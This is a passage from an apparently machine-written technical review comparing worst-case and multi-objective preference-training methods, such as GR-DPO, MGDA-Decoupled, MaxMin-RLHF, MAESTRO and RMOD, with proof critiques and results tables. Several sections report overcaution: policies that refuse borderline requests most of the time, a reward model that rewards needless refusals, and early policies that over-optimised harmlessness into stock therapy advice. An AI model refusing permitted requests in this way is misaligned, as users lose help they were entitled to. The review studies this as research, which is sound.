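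The two results for equal weights with clipping give a rough idea of the noise. One comes from the reweighting version and the other from the resampling version, but with equal weights these are nearly the same procedure, because both sample and weight all tasks equally. Their averages differ by 0.6 points, and their AlpacaEval scores are 9.7% and 13.9%. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method and mixture, so a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

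Clipping seems to help by preventing overfitting. Equal sampling with the ordinary loss cut the MBPP score from 49.9% to 27.7%, while the same sampling with clipping raised it to 52.2%. In the resampling run without clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half an epoch. Clipping therefore works like early stopping for each task separately. This matches the evidence from classifiers that regularisation matters at least as much as the weights.

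The researchers also trained with fixed weights, set to their average over an earlier AutoMixAlign run. Fixed weights scored 54.09 with reweighting, almost the same as adapting the weights throughout, but 50.70 with resampling, slightly worse than training on pooled data. The evidence that weights need to keep changing during training is mixed.

### Eleven tasks, ten of them identical

Another experiment shows when the choice between reweighting and resampling matters. Corrado and colleagues used 10,000 safety comparisons as one task and ten copies of a 250-comparison coding set as ten separate tasks, then trained for one epoch on all 12,500 comparisons.

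The reweighting version drew equally from the 11 tasks, so it trained on only about 1,136 safety comparisons, and its share of non-toxic responses never exceeded 90%. The resampling version quickly began drawing more safety comparisons, and its share reached almost 100%.

The duplicates don't change the worst-case objective, but they change how much safety data an algorithm uses when it samples every task equally. The result shows a risk of equal sampling, but it isn't evidence against reweighting in general. If the algorithm had drawn comparisons at their natural rates and weighted the losses to compensate, 80% of the draws would have been safety comparisons.

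### A gap in the convergence proof

For the resampling version, Corrado and colleagues state a theorem that bounds the highest average loss on any task. If losses are between 0 and 1 and the model player has low regret, then after enough rounds this loss is at most V + ε, where V is the lowest worst-task loss any model can reach and ε is a chosen tolerance.

The proof in the appendix supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Its first step holds only with probability 1 − δ and requires at least 6k ln(k/δ) / (ε/8)² rounds, where k is the number of tasks, but neither condition appears in the theorem. For three tasks, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 472,000 rounds.

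The last step of the proof also leaves out the algorithm's weighted loss, which the regret bound for the weights compares with the estimated loss on the hardest task. The proof assumes that half of all draws are uniform across tasks, so the missing term can be up to twice the average loss on the sampled tasks. Restoring it gives a bound of 3V + ε instead of V + ε. If V is 0.6, the corrected bound is above 1.8, which is useless for losses that can't exceed 1.

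The result could still hold despite the problem in this proof, since Exp3-IX, the corrected bandit method described earlier, converges to V. The factor of three also matters less for excess loss than for raw loss. If one model can match every specialist, the lowest worst-case excess loss is zero, so multiplying it by three doesn't change it.

### GR-DPO and groups of people

GR-DPO came a year earlier. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity g to each prompt and minimise the largest DPO loss over groups. If group g supplies N_g of the N comparisons, each training step does the following:

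1. Draw a comparison from the pooled data, so that group g comes up with probability N_g / N.
2. Multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(ηNℓ / N_g), where ℓ is the loss on that comparison and η is the step size.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on Nα_gℓ / N_g.

The factor N / N_g compensates for how rarely a small group appears. In the experiment with survey data, China supplied 309 of 2,539 questions and Japan 712, so the factor multiplied the loss on a Chinese comparison by 8.2 and the loss on a Japanese one by 3.6.

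Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and bounded, the worst-group loss after T steps is within order 1/√T of the best achievable value. This covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. If the starting model gives all answers equal probability, the DPO loss for such a policy depends only on a linear function of the difference between the two answers' features. An explicit reward model with a trainable last layer has the same loss, so the result applies to it too. However, the result holds for the average of the parameters over all steps, while the algorithm as printed returns the parameters from the last step.

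*TPO* later extended this approach by letting the labels and the prompts within each group shift, as well as the group weights. The protection against label shifts amounts to an extra penalty on the margin between the two answers.

### Making both training steps robust

Developers could apply the worst-case rule when they fit the reward, when they train the policy, or both. Ramesh and colleagues show that the second step makes no difference when the prompt names the group. For a given reward function r and prompt x_g, the penalised objective for a policy π equals

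β log Z(x_g) − β KL(π(·|x_g) ‖ π*(·|x_g)),

where π* is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, and Z is the rescaling constant. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy for every prompt, which makes it the best for every group, including the worst-off one. Maximising the worst group's result therefore gives the same policy as maximising the average.

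Making the policy step robust doesn't change the link between reward and policy that DPO relies on, so a worst-group reward loss gives GR-DPO with or without a robust policy step. A robust policy step can't replace a robust reward loss, because an ordinary reward loss would still give ordinary DPO. The first version of the GR-DPO paper stated this incorrectly, and the published proposition corrects it.

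The result doesn't extend to value dimensions. If the helpfulness reward is higher for answering a prompt and the harmlessness reward is higher for refusing it, no single policy maximises both, so a worst-case rule in policy training can change the outcome.

### What GR-DPO achieved

Ramesh and colleagues first used artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons, and ran the experiment with 20 random seeds. They varied the sizes of the groups, how their answers were distributed, or both. GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO in all three cases. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size came close to GR-DPO when only the sizes differed, but had no effect when the groups were the same size and differed in difficulty.

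To test the method on real opinions, they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular one in the given country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They replaced the DPO loss with the Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) loss, a squared loss that penalizes deviations from a fixed gap between the two answers and so discourages extreme confidence. Over five seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss, a higher worst-country accuracy and smaller differences between countries than ordinary IPO. They present these results as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other studies.

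The algorithm gave the most weight to groups 2 and 5, on which the starting model already performed worst. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting by inverse size would have reduced the weight on a country that needed more. This is the study's clearest evidence for tracking losses rather than balancing the data. But the groups are people in different countries, and the prompt told the model which country to answer for, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflicts between value dimensions.

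### When gradients conflict

Group DRO sets its weights using only the losses, not the changes to the model that would reduce them. Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that this lets a majority of similar dimensions override one that conflicts with them.

Suppose five dimensions have equal losses. Four have the gradient (1, 0.5), and the fifth, harmlessness, has (−1, 0.5). Group DRO gives them equal weights, so the combined gradient is (0.6, 0.5). A small step of size s against it lowers each of the first four losses by 0.85s and raises the harmlessness loss by 0.35s. Group DRO would shift weight to harmlessness only after its loss had risen above the others.

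The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for a direction that lowers every loss at once. It chooses non-negative coefficients c_i that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

min_c ‖Σ_i c_i g_i‖, where g_i is the gradient of dimension i.

In the example, harmlessness gets half the weight and the four similar dimensions share the other half. The combined gradient is then (0, 0.5), and a step against it lowers all five losses by 0.25s. In general, the shortest combination d satisfies ⟨g_i, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖² for every dimension, so a small enough step against d reduces every loss unless d is zero.

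If d is zero, no direction improves every dimension, and MGDA stops. It can stop with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 even if a small increase in the first would greatly reduce the second. MGDA is designed to avoid making any dimension worse during training, whereas worst-dimension training minimizes the highest loss.

### From MGDA to MGDA-Decoupled

Plain MGDA gives most of its weight to dimensions with short gradients. A dimension the model has already learned has a gradient near zero, so it can receive almost all the weight and stall training. One remedy, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues call MGDA-Normalised, divides each gradient by its length. Their own method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss to choose the coefficients, then applies them to the original gradients. This favours dimensions whose gradients are short relative to their remaining loss, which suggests those dimensions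 are further from their optimum.

Using the original gradients in the last step removes the guarantee that every loss falls. Suppose two dimensions have losses of 3 and 1 and gradients (3, 1.5) and (−1, 0.5). Dividing by the losses gives (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so each gets half the weight. The combined original gradient is (1, 1), and a step against it raises the second loss. When the losses are equal, the method is identical to plain MGDA and the guarantee holds. DPO training starts with equal losses, because every dimension has a loss of ln 2 before the policy changes.

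Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the methods on a problem with two parameters and two losses:

L₁ = θ₁² + (θ₂ − 1)²

L₂ = 20[exp((θ₁² + θ₂² − 1)²) − 1].

Both losses are zero at (0, 1). Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where they are 2.08 and 2.16. But the gradient of L₂ is about eight times as long as that of L₁ and points largely the opposite way. With nearly equal losses, group DRO starts with nearly equal weights, so L₂ dominates and L₁ rises at first. MGDA-Decoupled gives L₁ 91% of the weight, and both losses fall. These are the steps each method needed to get within 0.01 of the solution:

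| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 319 |
| Group DRO | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | Stalled |

The example shows how the shape of the losses can slow training, but it involves no lasting trade-off because one model is perfect on both losses. Every method that converges therefore reaches the same answer. Group DRO's speed also depends on its step size, which was only 0.01 here.

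### Little difference on UltraFeedback

The same researchers then trained two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the four UltraFeedback dimensions for one epoch. They used 49,000 prompts for training and 15,000 for testing. For each test prompt, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the answer in the dataset that had the highest total rating, and judged each dimension separately. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The table gives it for each model's worst dimension:

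| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | −61.4 |
| DPO on summed ratings | 4.7 | −58.8 |
| Equal weights | 5.2 | −57.4 |
| Group DRO | 5.3 | −57.7 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 5.6 | −57.1 |

Group DRO scored 0.1 points higher than equal weights on Gemma and 0.3 points lower on Qwen. With 15,000 prompts, the standard error of one net win rate on Gemma's worst dimension is about 0.8 points, so both differences could be noise. Gemma's worst dimension also changed with the method, from honesty under equal weights to instruction-following under group DRO.

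MGDA-Decoupled did better than equal weights on all four dimensions for both models, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. It was the only method that significantly improved Gemma's overall quality, by 2.3 points over the starting model. The UltraFeedback experiments left out plain MGDA, which would have been a useful comparison because the two methods start out the same.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues offer several reasons for the small differences. The four datasets contain the same answers in different pairings, and ratings such as honesty and truthfulness often agree, so the gradients rarely conflict. They also used a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.5), which pulls all four dimensions in the same direction. Both models had already been through extensive instruction training, which left less room for improvement. The researchers expect larger gains where objectives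 conflict more directly, as helpfulness and harmlessness can, but didn't test this.

### Missing evidence for explicit reward models

A direct test would be to train the same explicit reward model once on the average loss and once on the largest per-dimension loss, then compare the two versions' accuracy on each dimension. No published experiment seems to do this for value dimensions. Corrado and colleagues list reward modelling as future work.

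*A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to worst-dimension training. They trained reward models on HelpSteer and used the validation losses on all five of its ratings to learn how much each part of the training data should count. Their objective minimises max_s λ_s f_s, where f_s is the validation loss on rating s and λ_s is a preference weight chosen by the developer. With equal preference weights, this would be worst-dimension training on validation loss.

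In the main experiment, however, they gave one rating a preference weight of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, then repeated this with other ratings given the 0.96 weight. Another rating could determine the maximum only if its loss were 96 times as high, so each run focused almost entirely on one rating. The method covered a wider range of trade-offs than three earlier methods. This shows how well it can favour a chosen dimension, but doesn't show whether it protects the weakest.

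Other work on explicit reward models changes the weights for purposes other than minimizing the worst-dimension loss. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns weights for mixed preference data to train a model for a chosen target dataset. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats each dataset's bias as a drift away from shared preferences and uses multi-objective training to reduce it.

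*PAFO* has the most useful numbers, although its groups are people and none of the models it compares minimises a worst-group loss. On the DSP dataset, three minority preference types each account for 5% of users. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

| Reward model | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| With information about the user | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minorities | 72.7 | 76.4 |
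| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The ordinary model did worse than chance for minorities because it had learned the majority's preferences. Telling the model about the user raised minority accuracy by 38 points. Giving minorities extra weight then raised their accuracy by another 3 points and lowered the majority's by 2. PAFO did better for both groups by training specialist models and having one model imitate the score gaps of whichever specialist matched the user. This implicitly gives more weight to groups on which the model lags behind the specialist.

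On a second dataset, Personal-LLM, extra weight raised minority accuracy from 70.3% to 73.3% and majority accuracy from 89.3% to 90.1%, so reweighting doesn't always involve a trade-off. But most of the improvement on DSP came from information about the user, which can't resolve a conflict between value dimensions.

### When adaptive weights helped

The fairest comparison for an adaptive method is a model with equal fixed weights, which also corrects for unequal amounts of data. For AutoMixAlign, the table uses the version with the higher average.

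| Experiment | Measure | Gain over equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMixAlign, all three tasks | Benchmark average | 9.4 |
| The same, against equal weights with clipping | Benchmark average | 1.8 |
| AutoMixAlign, helpfulness and coding | Benchmark average | 6.3 |
| AutoMixAlign, helpfulness and harmlessness | Benchmark average | 0.6 |
| Group DRO on UltraFeedback, Gemma | Worst net win rate | 0.1 |
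| Group DRO on UltraFeedback, Qwen | Worst net win rate | −0.3 |

The large gains came from distinct tasks with separate datasets, where ordinary training learned one task at the expense of another. Coding and general chat need different skills, and the prompt usually shows which ones are needed. One model can therefore do well on both, and the weights mainly control how much it trains on each. Much of the 9.4-point gain also reflects equal sampling's poor performance on coding, a problem that clipping alone largely fixed.

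With helpfulness and harmlessness, most of the benefit came from correcting for unequal amounts of data. Replacing pooled data with equal sampling raised the average by 3.8 points, and AutoMixAlign added only 0.6 more. Ramesh and colleagues likewise say that GR-DPO offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly difficult.

The differences nearly vanished on UltraFeedback, where the same answers have ratings on every dimension and those ratings often agree. In theory, average and worst-dimension training should differ most when the same answers are rated on every dimension but the ratings often conflict over which answer is better, as in the refusal example. None of these experiments used a dataset built to test this prediction.

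## Applying the worst-case rule when the policy is trained or answers are chosen

A reward model can rank answers equally well on every dimension and still produce a policy that favors some dimensions over others. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but policy training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores and β is the penalty coefficient. Suppose a reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the typical gap is 1 on helpfulness pairs and 4 on harmlessness pairs. At β = 1, the odds are multiplied by about 3 in a typical helpfulness pair and by about 55 in a typical harmlessness pair.

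The difference remains even in a well-calibrated model, because the gap then equals the log-odds of the labels, which is 2.9 where 95% of annotators agree and 0.6 where 65% do. The policy therefore changes most on the dimension with the clearest labels, regardless of its importance.

The same thing happens when a developer keeps a separate score for each dimension and adds them up later. Here are three possible answers to a borderline request:

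| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Mean after dividing harmlessness by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.675 |
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

If the starting model gives all three answers the same probability and β is 0.1, training on the mean makes the policy refuse 88% of the time. If the harmlessness scores are first divided by 4 to match the range of the helpfulness scores, the policy gives the careful answer 74% of the time and refuses 13% of the time. The division changes no ranking, so both scores are as accurate as before.

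A developer could therefore apply the worst-case rule later, to the policy's rewards or to individual answers, where it acts directly on behaviour. But applying it during reward training has the advantage that the rule compares losses, which, unlike reward scores, share a unit and a reference point across dimensions. The reference point is ln 2, the loss on every dimension for a model that scores all answers equally.

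### Scores without a common zero

Which answer has the highest minimum score depends on where each scale has its zero. In the table, it is the careful answer, with a minimum of 0.6. If the developer subtracts 3.5 from every harmlessness score, the minimums become 0, −0.5 and −3.5, and the refusal is selected. If the developer adds 2 instead, helpfulness is always the lower score, and the full answer is selected. The answer with the highest mean is the same in all three cases, because the constant changes every answer's mean equally. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant, so without further adjustment the minimum can select any of the three answers.

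Developers usually normalise the scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF experiment, shifted and rescaled the reward model so that the starting model's answers had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, to keep the scale consistent across training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) did the same for each of five rewards on UltraFeedback before taking a worst case over them. A score of −1 then means one standard deviation below the starting model's average on that dimension, and the lowest score identifies the dimension on which an answer does worst relative to that average.

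This makes the scores easier to compare, but two problems remain. First, Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ between prompts. A harmlessness model might score every answer about weapons below every answer about gardening, and the minimum would then depend only on harmlessness for prompts about weapons. Subtracting each dimension's average over several sampled answers to the same prompt corrects this. Second, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences on dimensions where answers hardly vary. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, so a trivial lapse in coherence could count as much as a serious factual error.

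Where each score's zero is set also matters in the earlier refusal example, where 20% of helpfulness labels and 70% of harmlessness labels favour refusing. Separate calibrated reward models would score answering 1.39 above refusing for helpfulness, and refusing 0.85 above answering for harmlessness. If the developer shifts each model's scores so that the two answers average zero, and the penalty is small, a policy that maximises the lower of its two average scores refuses half the time. If the worse answer on each dimension scores zero instead, the policy refuses 62% of the time. Worst-dimension reward training scores both answers equally, so it leaves the starting model's odds unchanged.

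### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the minimum in policy training. It deals with groups of people and starts from what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, let φ* be the parameters that fit everyone's pooled labels and φ_u the parameters that fit group u. Then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D),

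where η_u is the group's share of the labels, D is the greatest length of a feature vector, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their label rates. If a minority that supplies 10% of the labels prefers an answer 90% of the time and the majority prefers it 20% of the time, ε is 0.7, and with D = 1 the mismatch is at least 0.16.

A second bound, on the policy, compares how well group u does under the pooled policy with how well it would do under a policy trained only for that group. The guaranteed gap is proportional to ε(1 − η_u), although the steps in the proof sketch seem to give the square of this product, which is smaller. Either way, the result shows less than its name suggests, because when two groups want opposite things, no single policy can serve each group as well as its own policy would, however many reward models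 the developer trains. MaxMin-RLHF also has such a gap and only divides it differently between the groups.

The method has two stages:

1. Fit one reward model per group. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Train the policy. At each iteration, find the group with the lowest average reward and take a reinforcement learning step on that group's reward alone, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

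Each comparison's value dimension is already known, so the first stage reduces to training one specialist reward model per dimension. The second stage moves all the weight to the worst-off group at once, as in the older group DRO algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. The algorithm as printed also compares rewards directly across groups. Because the reward models are trained separately, their zero points are arbitrary, and the choice of the worst-off group depends on them.

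Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2. A simulated majority, with 80% of the labels, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily satisfy both preferences, so the experiment shows the harm of ignoring a minority but gives little evidence about hard trade-offs.

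The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing users who had contrasting preferences. With equal groups, a single reward model reached 67% accuracy for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates for the worse-served group in each pair, in per cent:

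| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| Third | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Balancing the groups raised the worse win rate by about 7 points on average, and MaxMin-RLHF added about 3 more. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 3-point gain could be noise. As in the DPO experiments, correcting an imbalance in the data seems to account for most of the benefit.

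### Gradual weights during reinforcement learning

A developer can avoid abrupt switching by giving every reward some weight and adjusting the weights a little at each step. *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2024) does this by applying group DRO to the rewards while the policy trains. Since a high reward is good and a high loss is bad, the multiplicative-weights rule changes sign, and each weight is multiplied by exp(−ηr_i), where η is the step size and r_i is the average reward on dimension i. If two equally weighted rewards average 0.2 and 0.8, one update with η = 1 gives the weaker dimension 65% of the total weight.

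Weights can also change for other reasons. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts them during online reinforcement learning and reports better trade-offs than its baselines on every objective it considers, including practical ones such as answer length. Better trade-offs give a developer more good policies to choose from, but don't by themselves favour the one whose weakest objective scores highest.

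### MAESTRO and the hardest trade-offs

MAESTRO (Lee et al., October 2026) trains one policy to follow a trade-off stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The policy's reward is a weighted average of the separate rewards, using the weights in the prompt. Earlier methods of this kind drew the training trade-offs from a fixed distribution. In MAESTRO, an adversary keeps changing the distribution so that training concentrates on the trade-offs the current policy handles worst.

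The adversary uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. It has one positive parameter α_i per dimension. If all the parameters are 1, every trade-off is equally likely. Larger values concentrate the draws around one trade-off, and values below 1 push them towards the extremes. At each iteration, the adversary draws B trade-offs, samples an answer under each, and computes

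g_i = (1/B) Σ_j (R_j − R̄)(log w_{j,i} − E[log w_i]),

where R_j is the reward for the j-th answer, R̄ is the batch average, and w_{j,i} is the weight on dimension i in the j-th trade-off. It then updates

α_i ← α_i exp(−ηg_i).

A positive g_i means answers did better than average when dimension i had a lot of weight, so the update reduces α_i and the adversary draws fewer such trade-offs. The update can also shift the distribution towards even trade-offs. With two dimensions and both parameters at 1, the expected log weight is −1, while an even trade-off has a higher log weight of −0.69 for each dimension. If even trade-offs get below-average rewards, both parameters grow and the adversary draws more of them. The policy then trains on trade-offs from the updated distribution.

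Lee and colleagues motivate this with their proof, described earlier, that an average can rise while the hardest cases get worse. If the hard trade-offs make up 10% of the distribution, a change that lowers their reward by Δ and raises all the others by Δ improves the average by 0.8Δ. The proof shows that the two objectives can conflict, but not how often training produces such a change.

To limit the scaling problem, the adversary replaces each raw reward with roughly the share of the batch that the answer beats on that dimension, which always lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary rescaling to a common range gave similar results in the experiments. The policy still trains on the raw weighted rewards, so a reward with a larger scale influences it more than the stated percentages suggest. Lee and colleagues describe the adversary's step as a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the worst-case objective.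 The step is also noisy because each batch contains only eight answers.

The experiments compared MAESTRO with four other methods for training Llama 2 7B. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups average the parameters of several specialist policies, Panacea trains one policy on a fixed distribution of trade-offs, and Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model on prompts that state target scores. The table shows each method's average weighted reward at its worst trade-off for two pairs of objectives on the BeaverTails safety dataset. It also shows the training time for the first pair.

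| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.1 |

Training a separate policy for each of the 11 trade-offs took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO also had the largest hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores a set of policies covers. On the first pair, its hypervolume was 10.6, compared with 9.5 for Bone Soups. These gaps are large relative to the variation over five random seeds, and MAESTRO stayed ahead when other reward models graded the same answers. On summarisation, where summary quality and faithfulness to the original hardly conflict, MAESTRO had about the same hypervolume as Bone Soups and a lower score on its worst trade-off.

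Because the methods in the table differ in much more than how they choose trade-offs, a cleaner test of the adversary is to compare it with a fixed distribution of trade-offs under the same training procedure. On HH-RLHF, a fixed distribution concentrated on even trade-offs covered almost the same range of helpfulness and harmlessness as MAESTRO, but scored somewhat lower across that range. For humour and helpfulness, that distribution was the worst of the three that Lee and colleagues tried, and MAESTRO's advantage was much bigger. The adversary's main benefit may be that developers don't have to find a suitable distribution for each pair of objectives by trial and error.

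MAESTRO also protects something different from a weak dimension. The policy is given the weights before it answers, so it can score well on a request for 100% harmlessness by refusing everything and on a request for 100% helpfulness by answering everything. In the experiments, it scored far higher at both extremes than in the middle. When asked for animals to hunt for fun, the trained model listed some with full weight on helpfulness, added a reminder about licences and local laws with equal weights, and refused with full weight on harmlessness. A user who asks for 100% helpfulness gets no protection on harmlessness, so somebody still has to decide which trade-offs to allow.

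### Taking the minimum over sampled answers

The worst-case rule can also be applied after the policy is trained. In best-of-K sampling, a model writes K answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and the user sees only the one rated best. In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024) proposed selecting the answer whose lowest score across the criteria is highest when nobody knows how much weight a user gives each criterion. They used this method mainly to study the properties of the worst-case objective and hoped that later work would find more practical algorithms.

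This is stricter than MaxMin-RLHF's comparison of averages, because usefulness and safety can balance on average even when half the answers are useful but harmful and the other half are safe but useless.

Son and colleagues tested best-of-K with the small language model Gemma-2-2b on 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF. They scored candidates with a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model, then asked GPT-4o to rate the selected answers on each dimension separately. An answer wins if the lower of its two ratings exceeds the lower rating of the starting model's answer. These were the win rates, in per cent:

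| Candidates selected by | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two scores | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Mean of the two scores | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Harmlessness score only | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Helpfulness score only | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |

The strict minimum did worse than the mean at every K, even though a high minimum improves the test score. Ignoring the harmlessness score did best. Son and colleagues attribute the poor results at larger K to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, since a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain one that this model overrates. The same error can affect the minimum whenever harmlessness has the lower score.

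Lee and colleagues independently found that this same GPT-2 reward model rewards needless refusals. The noise problem from reward training therefore returns in a different form, because a worst-case rule gives the most influence to whichever dimension scores lowest, even if that score is unreliable.

*DARC* limits that influence with a softer rule. It reranks candidate answers by a smoothed worst-case score, without retraining, and developers can cap or penalise how far that score falls below the mean. The method addresses disagreement between raters, not between value dimensions. *DARC* reports less disagreement and fewer very bad outcomes, with competitive average quality.

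### RMOD, which reweights while the model writes

Son and colleagues' own method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), applies the rule several times within one answer. It needs a value function for each dimension, a model that reads a partial answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. For every block of, say, 16 tokens, RMOD

1. samples K possible continuations from the starting model,
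2. predicts each continuation's value V_g on every dimension g,
3. finds the worst-case dimension weights w for this set of continuations,
4. keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and moves on to the next block.

The weights come from a game like the one in reward training. For fixed weights, the best policy again multiplies the probability of each continuation z by an exponential of its score, here exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g(z)) with λ = 1/β. Substituting this policy into the objective leaves a problem in the weights alone:

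min_w log E_z[exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g(z))],

where the average is over the starting model's continuations. The problem is convex and has only as many unknowns as there are dimensions, so solving it takes little time next to running the language model. At the solution, all dimensions with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight are at least as high. This mirrors how losses equalise in worst-dimension training.

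The practical algorithm departs from this solution. Son and colleagues state, and their experiments showed, that a small λ spreads the weights evenly and a large λ concentrates them. But when λ is close to zero, the expression above is roughly λ times the weighted average value under the starting model, so minimizing it puts all the weight on the weakest dimension. The even weights probably arise because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, whose size shrinks with λ. The printed update also multiplies each dimension's value by its current weight inside the exponent. If two dimensions have fixed values of 1 and 2, and the algorithm rescales the weights after each step, they settle at two-thirds and one-third, while the true worst case puts all the weight on the first. RMOD may therefore behave more like a blend of the mean and the minimum than its objective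 implies.

The next table compares RMOD against equal weighting on HH-RLHF, using 16 candidates and blocks of 16 tokens. It also includes a distilled version, made by fine-tuning the model on RMOD's answers to 16,000 prompts, and two policies trained with equal weights on both rewards. The worst-case reward comes from the reward models used for selection and training, and the win rate comes from GPT-4o.

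| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate (%) | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1 | 3.28 |
| Equal weights, block by block | 1.12 | 57.6 | 3.14 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9 | 0.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6 | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8 | 0.32 |

RMOD clearly beats equal weights on the rewards it optimises, but its lead is only 1.5 points with an outside judge, about the standard error of one win rate. Choosing in short blocks raised the worst-case reward more than changing the weights did. With equal weights, going from whole answers of 256 tokens to blocks of 16 raised it from 0.71 to 1.12, and switching to worst-case weights added another 0.15. Best-of-16 on the helpfulness score alone had a win rate of 58.5%, within a point of RMOD, and took less than a third of the time.

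Sample answers in the paper also suggest that equal weights failed partly because a better answer wasn't among the candidates. When the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body, its answer scored 1.88 on harmlessness and −0.35 on helpfulness with equal weights, and 1.41 and 1.15 with RMOD. The RMOD answer has a higher sum as well as a higher minimum, so equal weighting would have selected it if both finished answers had been available. Decoding in blocks fixes the opening before the rest of the answer is written, and RMOD may do better by avoiding openings that lead to a low score on one dimension.

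On UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues added a safety reward to four others. Equal weights improved the other dimensions but reduced safety, while RMOD raised safety with small losses elsewhere. When they removed safety, leaving dimensions that tend to agree, RMOD still scored higher than equal weights on all four. In a third experiment, they increased the number of values from two to ten. RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights, but the worst-case reward fell for both methods as values were added.

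### Over-optimising the easy dimension

A policy can also score too high on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness because a flat refusal is close to the best answer in the harmlessness data.

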